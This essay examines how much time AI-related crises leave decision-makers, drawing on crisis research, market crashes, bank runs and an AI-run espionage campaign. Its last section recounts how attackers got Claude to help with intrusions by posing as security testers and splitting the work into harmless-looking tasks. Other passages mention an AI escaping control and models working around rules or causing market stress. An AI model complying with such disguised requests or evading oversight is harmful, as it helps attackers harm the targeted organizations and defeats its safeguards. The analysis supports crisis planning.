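# How much time AI crises leave decision-makers

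## What time pressure is and how to measure it

Time pressure is the need to decide before one has finished gathering facts, thinking and asking for advice. Scholars of foreign policy have studied it since the 1960s, mostly in military confrontations between states. More recently, it has come up in connection with artificial intelligence. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the US government would handle three "time-sensitive" threats from AI. In the first, a powerful AI system escapes human control. In the second, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. In the third, users bypass a public model's safeguards and use it to develop biological weapons. Each threat would require a decision from a principal, the person or small group with the authority to make it, such as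 a president, minister, regulator or chief executive.

A principal in a hurry can leave out challenging advisers, the people or AI systems whose role or habit is to question what the principal is inclined to do. They are the easiest to leave out because hearing them takes time and may unsettle a decision that the principal has nearly made. Sometimes the hurry is real and listening would do more harm than good, but sometimes the principal doesn't want to listen anyway and uses urgency as an excuse. To tell which is true in a crisis involving AI, one has to know what a crisis is, how long it leaves people to decide, and how much harm an hour of delay would do.

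### Short time and finite time

In *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969), the political scientist Charles Hermann gave an influential definition of a crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, restricts the time they have to respond before the situation changes, and surprises them. He treated threat, time and surprise as scales and sorted situations into eight types by where they fell on each. Four of these types involve a low threat and matter little here. The other four differ in how much time leaders have and whether they saw the situation coming.

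| Hermann's type | Time to decide | Foreseen? | One of his examples | How he expected leaders to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Short | No | North Korea's attack on the South, 1950 | A few top officials, free to bypass normal procedure |
| Innovative | Extended | No | Britain's notice in 1947 that it would stop aiding Greece | A wide search, open to new ideas |
| Reflexive | Short | Yes | The Berlin blockade, 1948 | A contingency plan with minor changes |
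| Deliberative | Extended | Yes | The first Soviet atomic bomb and the communist victory in China, 1949 | Hard bargaining between agencies |

On this scheme, leaders facing a grave and surprising threat can still consult widely unless time is short. Hermann expected leaders in a true crisis to rely on incomplete analogies with earlier events and on their prior views of who is hostile. He also expected them to suppress personal antagonisms because they feel a need for consensus, and to under-react or over-react more than they otherwise would. These were hypotheses, which he illustrated with cases but did not test in that essay. If he was right, leaders would be especially unwilling to hear a challenging adviser when one would be most useful.

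Michael Brecher, a political scientist at McGill University, later revised the definition for the International Crisis Behavior project, which catalogs the world's crises since the end of the First World War. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003) uses a version in which a state is in a foreign policy crisis when its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, finite time for response, and a high probability of military hostilities. This version drops surprise as a condition and changes "short" time to "finite" time. Brecher and Wilkenfeld had noted in an earlier article, *Crises in World Politics* (1982), that Hermann himself stopped treating surprise as a necessary condition.

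Under Hermann's definition, a leader who truthfully says "this is a crisis" has told listeners that time is short. Brecher's definition requires only that time be finite, so listeners still have to ask when it will run out. In August 1950, for example, Bulgaria decreed that all Turks living in the country must leave within three months, and Turkey faced a possible refugee crisis with a firm date. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, class the episode as a near crisis because the Turkish government perceived a threat and a time limit, but no raised probability of fighting. Three months is finite, but it is long enough to ask for a second opinion. The requirement of finite time is still useful because it separates a crisis from a slow trend that has no date by which a response loses its value.

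Most AI emergencies would fit the near-crisis definition better than the full one. A company that finds a dangerous capability in its own model faces a threat and perhaps a time limit, but no prospect of war. The near-crisis definition would cover this case if only it didn't require the threat to come from another state.

### How long governments have taken

The International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16* data, which cover 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021, record how quickly governments responded. They include 1,131 crisis actors, the project's term for states whose leaders perceived themselves to be in a crisis. For each actor, coders used diaries, memoirs and speeches to establish the date on which leaders perceived the trigger. They then identified the state's main response, the action that best captured the thrust of what it did, such as the American quarantine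 of Cuba in 1962. They dated the response to the day leaders decided on it, or to the day they carried it out if the decision date was unknown. The response time is the number of days from trigger to response, counting the trigger day as day 1.

Well-known cases, counted by the same rule, fall far apart:

- General Lucius Clay called for an airlift to Berlin on day 1, when Soviet forces began to stop traffic into the city in June 1948.
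- President Truman committed ground troops to Korea on day 6, counting from his first meeting on the North's attack.
- President Kennedy proclaimed the blockade of Cuba on day 8, counting from his first meeting on the Soviet missiles there.
- Britain and France attacked Egypt on day 98, counting from its nationalization of the Suez Canal in July 1956. In between, they had explored a conference of the canal's users and a United Nations resolution.

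Four famous cases cannot represent the distribution across more than a thousand cases, especially since Hermann chose them to illustrate different kinds of situation. They do show that decision-makers can respond to a grave, surprising threat within a week, as over Korea, or after three months, as over Suez. The same-day response came over Berlin, where American officials had foreseen the trouble and Clay had proposed an airlift by early April.

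Even the full distribution would be a poor guide to AI crises. The coders counted in whole days, so a response within a minute and a response within fifteen hours both appear as day 1. They also measured the time leaders took, which may be much less than the time they had. A government that answers on the first day may have been able to wait a month. The coders recorded how many people framed each response (one to four, five to ten, or more than ten), but they counted only political leaders and left out officials, military officers and other advisers. Researchers therefore have to consult the records of individual cases to learn whether anyone argued against a fast response by a small group.

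Leaders act on the time they believe they have, so a president who wrongly believes that an hour remains will behave like one who really has an hour. Hermann thought the evidence suggested that Truman's advisers felt more rushed over Korea than Kennedy's did over Cuba, by more than the difference in actual time would explain. *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers* (Margaret Hermann and Bruce Dayton, 2014) similarly found, across 81 crises that crossed borders, that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions and managed the crisis. Perceived time explains what leaders did, but judging whether they were right to do it also requires knowing the actual time.

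### The decision window and usable time

How fast an event runs is different from how long a principal has to decide about it, though people often confuse the two. In a machine-speed event, the main steps happen faster than a person can follow and approve them, as in the 2010 flash crash, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The plunge was too fast for anyone to hold a consultation or for a principal to make a considered decision. A pre-set response can work at that speed, because people decide on it in advance and a rule or a junior operator then triggers it. People can raise objections when the rule is written, which may be months before anything goes wrong. Machine speed is therefore a weak argument for letting one person decide alone, since an event that leaves no time to consult often leaves no time for the leader to decide either.

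For a decision-maker, the quantity that matters is the decision window, the time between learning of a problem and losing an option worth having. An event's speed doesn't determine the length of the window, because news of a slow event can arrive late and options can survive a fast one. On February 21, 1947, Britain told American officials that it would stop financing Greece at the start of April, which left a window of 39 days. In the Cuban missile crisis, American policymakers thought the window would close when the missiles became operational, because removing them after that would risk some of them being launched.

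Not all of the window is available for talking, because decisions take time to carry out. Usable time is what remains:

usable time = decision window − time needed to carry out the decision

Suppose a company learns that an intruder is copying its model weights and will finish in six hours, and that its engineers need two hours to cut the connection safely. The window is six hours, which leaves four hours of usable time to decide. Consultation time, the time needed to brief advisers, hear their objections and answer them, has to fit within those four hours. If it would take six, the company can't consult fully before it has to act.

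Much of this arithmetic depends on what people did before the crisis. Wasil and colleagues want government staff to interview employees of AI companies regularly, place auditors inside the companies and staff a hotline with people who can recognize an AI emergency. These measures would alert the government sooner and so lengthen the window. They also recommend emergency drills, which should shorten the time it takes to carry out a decision, and agreed triggers for activating a response plan, which would settle part of the decision in advance.

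AI may also reduce the time available to decide in a way that earlier crises did not. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, one generation of models makes a company's AI research two to three times faster, and the next makes it about ten times faster. At that pace, a safety board that meets once a month would have about ten months of progress at the old rate to review at each meeting, and far fewer chances to object before the next step.

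### When consultation is worth its cost

Having enough usable time does not make consultation worthwhile. A leader with four usable hours may still do better to act in the first ten minutes, if the harm is mounting. A simple test compares what consultation would gain with what the delay would cost. Consult if

p × L > c × t

Here p is the chance that consultation corrects a mistake, L is the loss that the correction would avoid, c is the expected extra harm from each further hour without a decision, and t is the consultation time in hours. The left side is the expected gain from consulting, and the right side is the expected harm from the delay.

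Suppose a mistaken decision would cost $1,000 million, and advisers would have a one in ten chance of catching the mistake after ten hours of work. The expected gain from consulting them is 0.1 × $1,000 million, or $100 million. Whether that gain justifies the delay depends on how fast the harm grows. The sums below are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Cost of delay per hour (c) | Cost of ten hours (c × t) | Expected gain (p × L) | Consult? |
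|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows slowly | 5 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| Harm grows fast | 20 | 200 | 100 | No |
| Harm grows fast, but a holding action slows it | 4 | 40 | 100 | Yes |

The break-even point is $10 million an hour, above which ten hours of consultation costs more than it is worth. At $20 million an hour, a four-hour consultation would cost $80 million and would still be worth it if it had the same chance of catching the error. A leader who says there is no time for a full review may be right, but may still have time to call the one person likely to disagree.

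The most useful idea in the test is the holding action in the last row of the table, a reversible step that limits harm while people deliberate, even if it doesn't solve the problem. Trading halts and the suspension of a model are examples. In the table's example, a holding action cuts the hourly cost of delay from $20 million to $4 million, which is enough to make consulting better than acting at once. Holding actions also have costs. When a model is suspended, its customers can't use it and its owner loses revenue. Since consultation costs $40 million here and gains $100 million, it is still worthwhile as long as the suspension costs the company less than another $60 million.

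Clay proposed the Berlin airlift as an interim measure, to start the day after the Soviets began to close the roads. Time was short because supplies in the city were dwindling and the United States wanted to reassure Europeans quickly. The flights eased both pressures, and President Truman and his advisers then had about a month before they agreed to continue the airlift on a larger scale for as long as the blockade lasted.

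The test depends on p and c, which nobody knows precisely during a crisis. The person best placed to estimate them is the principal, whose own judgment is in question. A leader who feels certain will put p close to zero and conclude from the test that there is no need to ask anyone. A partial remedy is to calculate how high p must be for consultation to be worthwhile. With c at 5, t at 10 and L at 1,000, p must exceed 0.05, so the principal need only judge whether advisers would catch a serious mistake more than one time in twenty. An organization's record of its past decisions could help with that judgment if someone has compiled it before the crisis.

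The harm from waiting also rarely grows at a steady hourly rate. Often waiting does almost no harm until an option disappears, and then nearly everything is lost. Usable time is the better guide in such crises. Decision-makers can consult freely until it runs out, but should not consult at all after that. The formula also omits information that arrives on its own during the wait, which can make delay valuable even if the advisers contribute nothing. It also adds all losses together, although a hasty decision and a slow one may harm different people.

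AI advisers can change p and t in either direction. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) put a group of technology and regional experts through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan, with a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military options and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it recommended what it did, and they wanted to weigh its advice against that of the human experts at the table. All this takes time, which raises t. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought the system could break up groupthink, and so raise p, if leaders used it to challenge their preferred plan and widen their options. They also thought it could make groupthink worse. One participant compared an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table, and an adviser with that much prestige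 may silence the others. The workshop produced informed opinion, not measurements, but its advice to train with a system beforehand fits the test, because leaders who have done so will spend less of the crisis working out whether to trust it.

### Urgency as a political act

So far the deadline has been a fact about the world that leaders may estimate well or badly. Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), deals instead with how people present an issue as urgent. In their theory, an issue becomes a security issue when someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state or a people, and an audience accepts this. They treat the declaration as a speech act, a statement that does something by being made, as a promise does. It licenses the speaker to break normal rules, for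 instance by acting in secret or cutting short debate. Urgency is part of the claim, because the speaker argues that nothing else will matter unless the threat is dealt with first.

On this view, the claim that "there is no time" is part of an argument about who gets to speak. Hermann had noticed the same effect without the theory, writing that short time, together with the power of high officials to commit the government, lets them ignore the usual procedures. But he took the time limit as given, whereas a securitization theorist would ask who announced it and what the announcement allowed them to do. Those questions are also worth asking about AI. A company's leaders can cite a rival's progress as grounds for skipping a safety review, and an official can set a date and then point to it, as the Pentagon did with its deadline to the AI company Anthropic.

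The obvious objection to treating urgency as a claim is that some threats, such as a missile in flight, are urgent whatever anyone calls them. Hermann argued more generally that most situations will change after a measurable period, whether or not the leaders affected have noticed. Buzan and his colleagues accepted that some claims persuade more easily because of what they point to, such as tanks massed at a border, but they studied the effect of the claim and set aside whether the danger was real. That is reasonable for a theory of politics, but it makes the theory little use for deciding whether a particular leader is right, since a true claim of urgency and a false one can be used to suspend the same rules. Advisers who treat every alarm as a maneuver will also waste hours when little time is available. The theory gives them a reason to check claims of urgency, which they have to do by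 measuring the time available and consulting a record of events.

The check starts with who or what set the deadline. If physics, an attacker or a spreading failure set it, no order from the principal can move it. An imposed deadline is one that somebody chose and could change. That person may be the principal, and the reason may have little to do with the threat. For example, Argentina's military rulers invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 under intense time pressure because they feared that inaction would bring down their regime.

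Leaders should identify which option they will lose when the deadline passes, such as the chance to remove missiles before anyone can fire them. A worse mood or a missed announcement does not count. If they cannot name such an option, they may have much longer to decide than it feels. The time available also depends on whether a holding action exists and how soon people can take it, since it may reduce even severe hourly harm enough to leave time for debate.

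The remaining question is who was consulted. The record has to show whether anyone whose job or habit was to object heard the plan while it could still change, and whether the principal answered them. A long list of names is not enough, because a principal can spend a week consulting people who agree.

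## Market crashes and bank runs

Exchanges record the time of every trade, so financial crashes are among the best-documented machine-speed events. Investigators can work out when a fall began, what stopped it and how long anyone had to intervene. Among crises at American markets and banks, one in 2010 lasted minutes, one in 2012 lasted most of an hour and one in 2023 lasted about two days. The trading programs involved followed simple fixed rules and were little like modern AI, but the records are still a good test of the claim that AI will leave financial leaders no time to think.

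### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US share prices had been falling for much of May 6, 2010, partly because of worries about Greece's finances, and buyers were holding back. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, orders waiting to buy E-mini futures fell from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion by early afternoon. E-minis are contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors use them to bet on the whole market or to insure against a fall.

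Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US shares and futures respectively, reconstructed the day. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes their timeline at length. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale would finish. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

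Tying sales to volume created a feedback loop, as the economist Donald Marron pointed out in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). The fund's selling raised trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began trading them among themselves, so volume soared although few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

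By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. CME Group, which runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, testified that the price then dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The drop triggered an automatic rule that stopped trading for five seconds so that buyers could return. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to climb. The E-mini had lost 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and it gained 6.4 percent in the next 23.

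Share prices followed, but less evenly. At 2:47 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average was 9.16 percent below the previous day's close, and it then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. But orders to sell some individual shares kept arriving when almost nobody was bidding. Many came from small investors who had left instructions to sell if the price fell. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. The buyers in such trades had posted "stub quotes", placeholder bids that they never expected anyone to accept. In *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro (2010), told Congress that human involvement would probably have prevented those sales. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

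The steepest part of the fall lasted about five minutes, and no regulator or exchange chief made a decision that stopped the fall. The pause that ended the slide in futures was triggered by a rule. People at lower levels did make decisions. Just before the steepest part, two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third that they believed had a technical fault. At many trading firms, software stopped trading so that staff could check their data and losses, and some firms then stayed out of the market. Pausing was a sensible holding action for each firm, but together the pauses removed buyers when the market had almost none left.

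The market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts all share trading after a large fall, did not take effect because it required a fall of 10 percent. Under the rules of the time, even a fall that large would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m.

The principals made their decisions afterward, over hours, months and years:

- On May 6, as the markets closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60 percent away from the last price before 2:40. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* gives the final count as 20,761 trades in 326 securities.
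- On May 10, Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges and of the brokerage industry's self-regulator, and they agreed on the outline of new rules.
- On June 10, the SEC approved a pause for certain shares that move 10 percent within five minutes, as Investment Executive's *SEC approves stock-by-stock circuit breaker rules* reported.
- In September, it approved clearer rules for canceling mistaken trades, and on November 5 it approved a ban on stub quotes.
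- On May 31, 2012, it approved a revised market-wide breaker and a new system of price limits for single shares.

Only the first of these decisions was made in a hurry. Officials could undo many of the worst trades after the crash, so they had more time to decide than the crash itself lasted. But they still had to pick a cutoff that afternoon, when any cutoff would help some known traders and hurt others. An investor who had sold at half price got nothing back. The SEC later criticized the process as unclear to the market, and the September rules set the cutoffs in advance.

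Finding the cause took much longer. Five days after the crash, Schapiro could not point to a single cause. The staff report, published on September 30, gave the fund's selling program a central role. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse by competing with slower traders for the last available contracts. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London. They believed his fake orders that day had contributed to the crash. An exchange chief deciding what to do at 2:45 p.m. would have known none of this, but the five-second pause worked because it did not require anyone to know the cause.

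### Knight Capital's 45 minutes and five days

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had more time than that but used it badly. On the morning of August 1, 2012, its computers sent millions of unintended orders over about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to an update the week before. A technician copied new code to only seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The update reused the software switch that had once turned that program on, so the old program started running when customers' orders arrived. It no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

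That is an average of about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes. A ten-minute meeting would have cost about $100 million, so Knight's staff had little time to talk while the orders were going out. But they had an earlier chance to act. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty program. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If someone had, Knight could have used the time before the market opened to fix one server at almost no cost. Instead, staff had to decide what to do after the losses had begun.

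Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. It had no procedure for such an incident, so technicians looked for the fault while the system kept running. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off the old program on those servers too. The chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Flanagan (2014), in *Lifetime Achievement*, that he was at home recovering from a knee operation when a colleague telephoned him.

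The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting it would have been a holding action. Knight would have lost some customers' business that morning, but it would have stopped the loss and had time to look for the fault and let skeptics question the diagnosis. Under a rule written months earlier, a junior technician could have disconnected the system. Without such a rule, the staff improvised a repair while Knight lost $10 million a minute, and nobody was assigned to question what they were doing.

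Knight's leaders then had until the following Monday morning to find the capital the firm needed to survive, which gave them time to consult a regulator and compare offers. Over the weekend, the company asked the SEC for permission to cancel more of the mistaken trades and, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012), the SEC refused. On Sunday, August 5, Knight turned down a $500 million loan from the hedge fund Citadel, as ABI's *Knight Is Said to Have Spurned 500 Million Citadel Loan* reported, and accepted about $400 million from a group of investors.

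Knight Capital's stockholders did not get to vote on its rescue. The new investors would receive preferred stock convertible into about 73 percent of the company, and the New York Stock Exchange normally requires a stockholder vote before a company issues that much. Knight Capital Group (2012) explained that its board's audit committee had used an exception for firms in financial danger, because waiting for a vote would have seriously jeopardized the company. There was probably no time to hear the people most likely to object, since Knight relied on short-term funding that could have disappeared within a day and a stockholder vote takes weeks. But the investors also imposed a deadline of their own. The exception required ten days' notice to stockholders before the new stock could convert or vote, the investors refused to wait that long, and the exchange agreed to change its rule.

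### Circuit breakers

Rules written after the flash crash helped contain Knight's errors. In a statement summarized by the law firm CMS (2012), Schapiro said that the new circuit breakers had halted some of the affected stocks and that exchanges had clear rules on which trades to cancel. The cancellation rules also left Knight with most of its losses, and Joyce complained that he would have liked more flexibility.

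A circuit breaker is both a pre-set response and a holding action. American exchanges publish such rules as proposals, and the SEC takes comments from critics before approving them. The main US rules for shares are these:

| What falls | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A single large company's share | Price stays at the edge of a band, usually 5 percent from its recent average, for 15 seconds | Trading in that share pauses for 5 minutes |
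| The S&P 500 | 7 percent below the previous close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 | 13 percent below the previous close | All share trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 | 20 percent below the previous close | Markets close for the day |

The 7 and 13 percent halts do not apply after 3:25 p.m., and smaller companies' shares have wider bands. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange still uses pauses of a few seconds for futures. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the aim as helping customers find a proper price again by giving them a moment to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is plenty of time for a trading program to do this. In fifteen minutes, a trader can call a client and a risk manager can add up the firm's losses, but a central bank can't design a lending program.

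The 7 percent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. On March 9, 12 and 16 the halt came within six minutes of the opening, and on March 18 it came at 12:56 p.m. Officials made the larger decisions while markets were closed. On Sunday, March 15, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee cut interest rates by a full percentage point instead of waiting for its scheduled meeting two days later. One member, Loretta Mester, voted against because she preferred a smaller cut. Even during one of the fastest market falls on record, the committee had time to hear an objection, vote and publish the dissent. The cut didn't calm investors, who sold so heavily on Monday morning that the rule stopped trading within seconds of the opening. The S&P 500 ended that day down 12 percent.

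A halt can also speed up the fall it is supposed to slow. Traders who expect the market to close may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and their selling pushes prices toward the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. China provided an example after it introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 4, 2016. A fall of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent ended the day. Prices crossed both thresholds on the first day and again on January 7, when they reached the second within minutes of trading resuming. Regulators suspended the breaker that night.

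The Chinese case is suggestive but not conclusive, since investors with bad news may keep selling whether or not a halt is near. The American evidence is mixed. On October 27, 1997, the Dow fell 350 points and triggered a half-hour halt. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds had been too low, but did not consider the fall large enough to be a true test. An industry working group that studied the March 2020 halts found no significant magnet effect and thought the halts had calmed trading. Spacing may be one reason for the difference between the two countries. American thresholds are six percentage points apart, compared with two in China, so American traders have less reason to rush to sell when trading resumes.

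### Silicon Valley Bank

Depositors can rush to withdraw their money much as investors rush to sell, but banks have no automatic pause on withdrawals. Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups and their investors, and about 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Its customers, many of whom knew one another, began to withdraw their money online. They withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and had asked for another $100 billion by Friday morning, together about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days in September 2008.

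California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on the morning of Friday, March 10, 2023, without waiting for the end of the business day. By then the regulator had little left to decide, because the bank couldn't pay. An emergency loan from the Federal Reserve might have given the bank more time, but the Federal Reserve's review that April found that the bank had pledged little collateral for such loans, had not tested the process in 2022 and could not move its securities quickly enough. The time needed to carry out the decision had used up the whole window, and doing the paperwork in advance would have left some of it free.

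Closing the bank worked as a holding action, since nobody could withdraw money over the weekend. It left one large question, which was whether the government should protect deposits above the insurance limit. The law normally requires the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. A "systemic risk exception" allows it to spend more, but only if several bodies agree:

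- At least two-thirds of the FDIC's board must recommend it.
- At least two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors must recommend it.
- The Treasury Secretary must then decide, after consulting the president, that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the exception would reduce the harm.

All of them had agreed by the evening of Sunday, March 12, for both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which New York's regulator closed that day. The Federal Reserve announced a new lending program for other banks at the same time, and depositors had access to all their money on Monday.

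Two boards, a cabinet secretary and a president were therefore able to consider the same proposal in about two and a half days. Either board could have blocked the rescue, so the consultation was more than a formality. The two Republicans on the FDIC's board had some reason to question a rescue backed by a Democratic administration, but they also voted for it.

The weekend was too short to settle everything. The FDIC looked for a buyer but didn't announce a sale until March 26, when First Citizens Bank agreed to take over the deposits and loans. The FDIC then estimated that the failure would cost its insurance fund about $20 billion. Officials also had little time to debate the precedent of rescuing large depositors, which mattered a great deal because depositors who expect a rescue have less reason to care whether their bank is sound. No one formally consulted the other banks, which would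 later have to refill the fund.

Monday morning was partly an imposed deadline. The FDIC's first plan was to give insured depositors their money by Monday and pay the others a portion within the following week. That plan would have left more time to find a buyer, but it would also have left startups unable to pay their staff, and officials feared that customers of similar banks would run as soon as those banks opened. They may have been right, but nobody can know how large that run would have been. President Roosevelt gained more time in March 1933 by closing every bank in the country for about a week, during which Congress passed an emergency banking law. A bank holiday would do far more damage now, because people and companies make payments around the clock, but a government facing a fast enough run could still order one.

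### Whether AI will make crises faster

In 2023, officials could use the weekend to respond because Silicon Valley Bank's depositors took two days to run and most other banks' depositors had not yet started. The economists Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) argue in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* that AI could take that time away. In their account, any bank or fund must choose after a shock whether to run or stay. Running means selling assets and refusing to lend, while staying means continuing to trade and perhaps buying. If most stay, prices recover and those that ran have lost money needlessly. If most run, the last to do so may go bankrupt. Each institution therefore tries to guess what the others will do and gains an advantage by acting first.

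People take days to decide whether to sell or stay in the market, because they have to gather information, argue and get approval. AI systems could reach a firm decision almost at once and know that rival systems were doing the same. VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, a summary of the argument, describes a reduction from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann add that faster selling moves prices further before anyone can adjust, so a shock that institutions could once have absorbed may become large enough to start a crisis. They also think that AI systems that judge a shock to be minor may all stay in the market and steady it more quickly than people would. Overall, they expect AI to smooth small disturbances and make serious crises more violent.

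Danielsson's (2026) lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, still list a "faster and more vicious" crisis among four main dangers. Two of the others would make such a crisis worse. Many institutions may rely on the same few models and so react alike, and private AI may learn to work around the rules while human supervisors struggle to keep up.

The cases above support part of this. Simple programs caused a crash within minutes in 2010 and ruined a large brokerage within an hour in 2012, and depositors with telephones and online accounts emptied a bank in two days. More capable software could plausibly act faster. But the 2010 crash did not bring down a major bank, and Silicon Valley Bank had been losing money on its bonds for more than a year before its depositors noticed. A system-wide crisis also requires many institutions to have too much debt or too little cash, and these weaknesses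 build up slowly. AI could shorten the panic without shortening this buildup, during which leaders have months to hear critics.

The speed of the panic itself depends a lot on how much authority institutions give their software. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee shared several of Danielsson and Uthemann's concerns in an April 2025 report. It warned that firms using similar models might take similar positions and sell together, and that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. But in a 2024 survey by the Bank and another British regulator, firms described only 2 percent of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. If a person must approve each decision to dump a portfolio, the crisis can move only as fast as people give approval. The survey predates the far more capable AI agents of 2026, so the figure may now be too low. Competition also gives firms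 a reason to drop the approval step, because a firm that waits for approval will sell after one that doesn't.

The International Monetary Fund came closest to measuring behavior. In October 2024 it reported that AI-run exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while most actively managed exchange-traded share funds took more than a year. It also found some signs that the AI-run funds traded more heavily during the turmoil of March 2020. However, these funds were few and small, and heavier trading doesn't necessarily cause a crash. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded in October 2025 that most authorities had only begun monitoring AI in finance and lacked good data. None of these bodies estimated how many hours an AI-driven crisis would leave decision-makers to respond.

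Recent market falls do not show AI at work either. On October 10, 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, cryptocurrency exchanges closed out more than $19 billion of bets made with borrowed money within about a day. Their programs sold automatically when customers' collateral ran short, which requires only a fixed rule. A fall caused by news about AI, such as the drop in Nvidia's shares after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model in January 2025, is not evidence that AI did the selling. Regulators would find it hard to tell. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used identified the account behind each order, but did not show whether a person, a fixed rule or an AI model chose to sell.

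If Danielsson and Uthemann are right about the speed, central banks could not wait for a Sunday meeting, because the selling would be over before members joined the call. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that authorities build their own AI systems and set up lending that starts automatically when stress passes a set level. This lending would work like a circuit breaker, but it would commit public money instead of stopping trades, and critics would again have to object before the crisis. An automatic loan is also harder to undo than a trading halt. The magnet effect suggests that traders change their behavior as a known threshold approaches. A bank's AI could similarly take larger risks if it could calculate when the central bank would have to lend.

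## Cyberattacks carried out by AI

A company can disconnect an infected computer without knowing who infected it, just as the rule that paused futures trading in 2010 worked before anyone knew what had caused the crash. A government that wants to punish the attacker does have to know who it was, and finding out usually takes much longer than the attack. Cyberattacks may therefore move too fast for leaders to discuss disconnecting computers but still leave them time to discuss retaliation.

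### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, the AI company Anthropic noticed that someone was using its AI model, Claude, to break into organizations' computers. The main record of the case is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic concluded that the attackers were a group sponsored by the Chinese state. They targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that they got into a handful.

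The attackers got Claude to help by pretending to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defenses. They also split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, at a peak rate of several operations per second.

The attack was fast, but people still made the main decisions, and it stopped at several points for them to approve the next step. They chose the targets, decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, approved the use of stolen passwords, and picked the data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours on a break-in and its operator spent two to ten minutes. In another, Claude took two to six hours to copy and sort a database, and the operator took five to twenty minutes. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it exaggerated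 some findings and reported passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic's response ran more slowly:

- In mid-September, it detected the activity and began to investigate at once.
- Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.
- On November 13, about two months after the detection, it told the public.

Anthropic did not give the date on which it told each victim or government, so outsiders can't work out whether any victim still had time to stop a theft.

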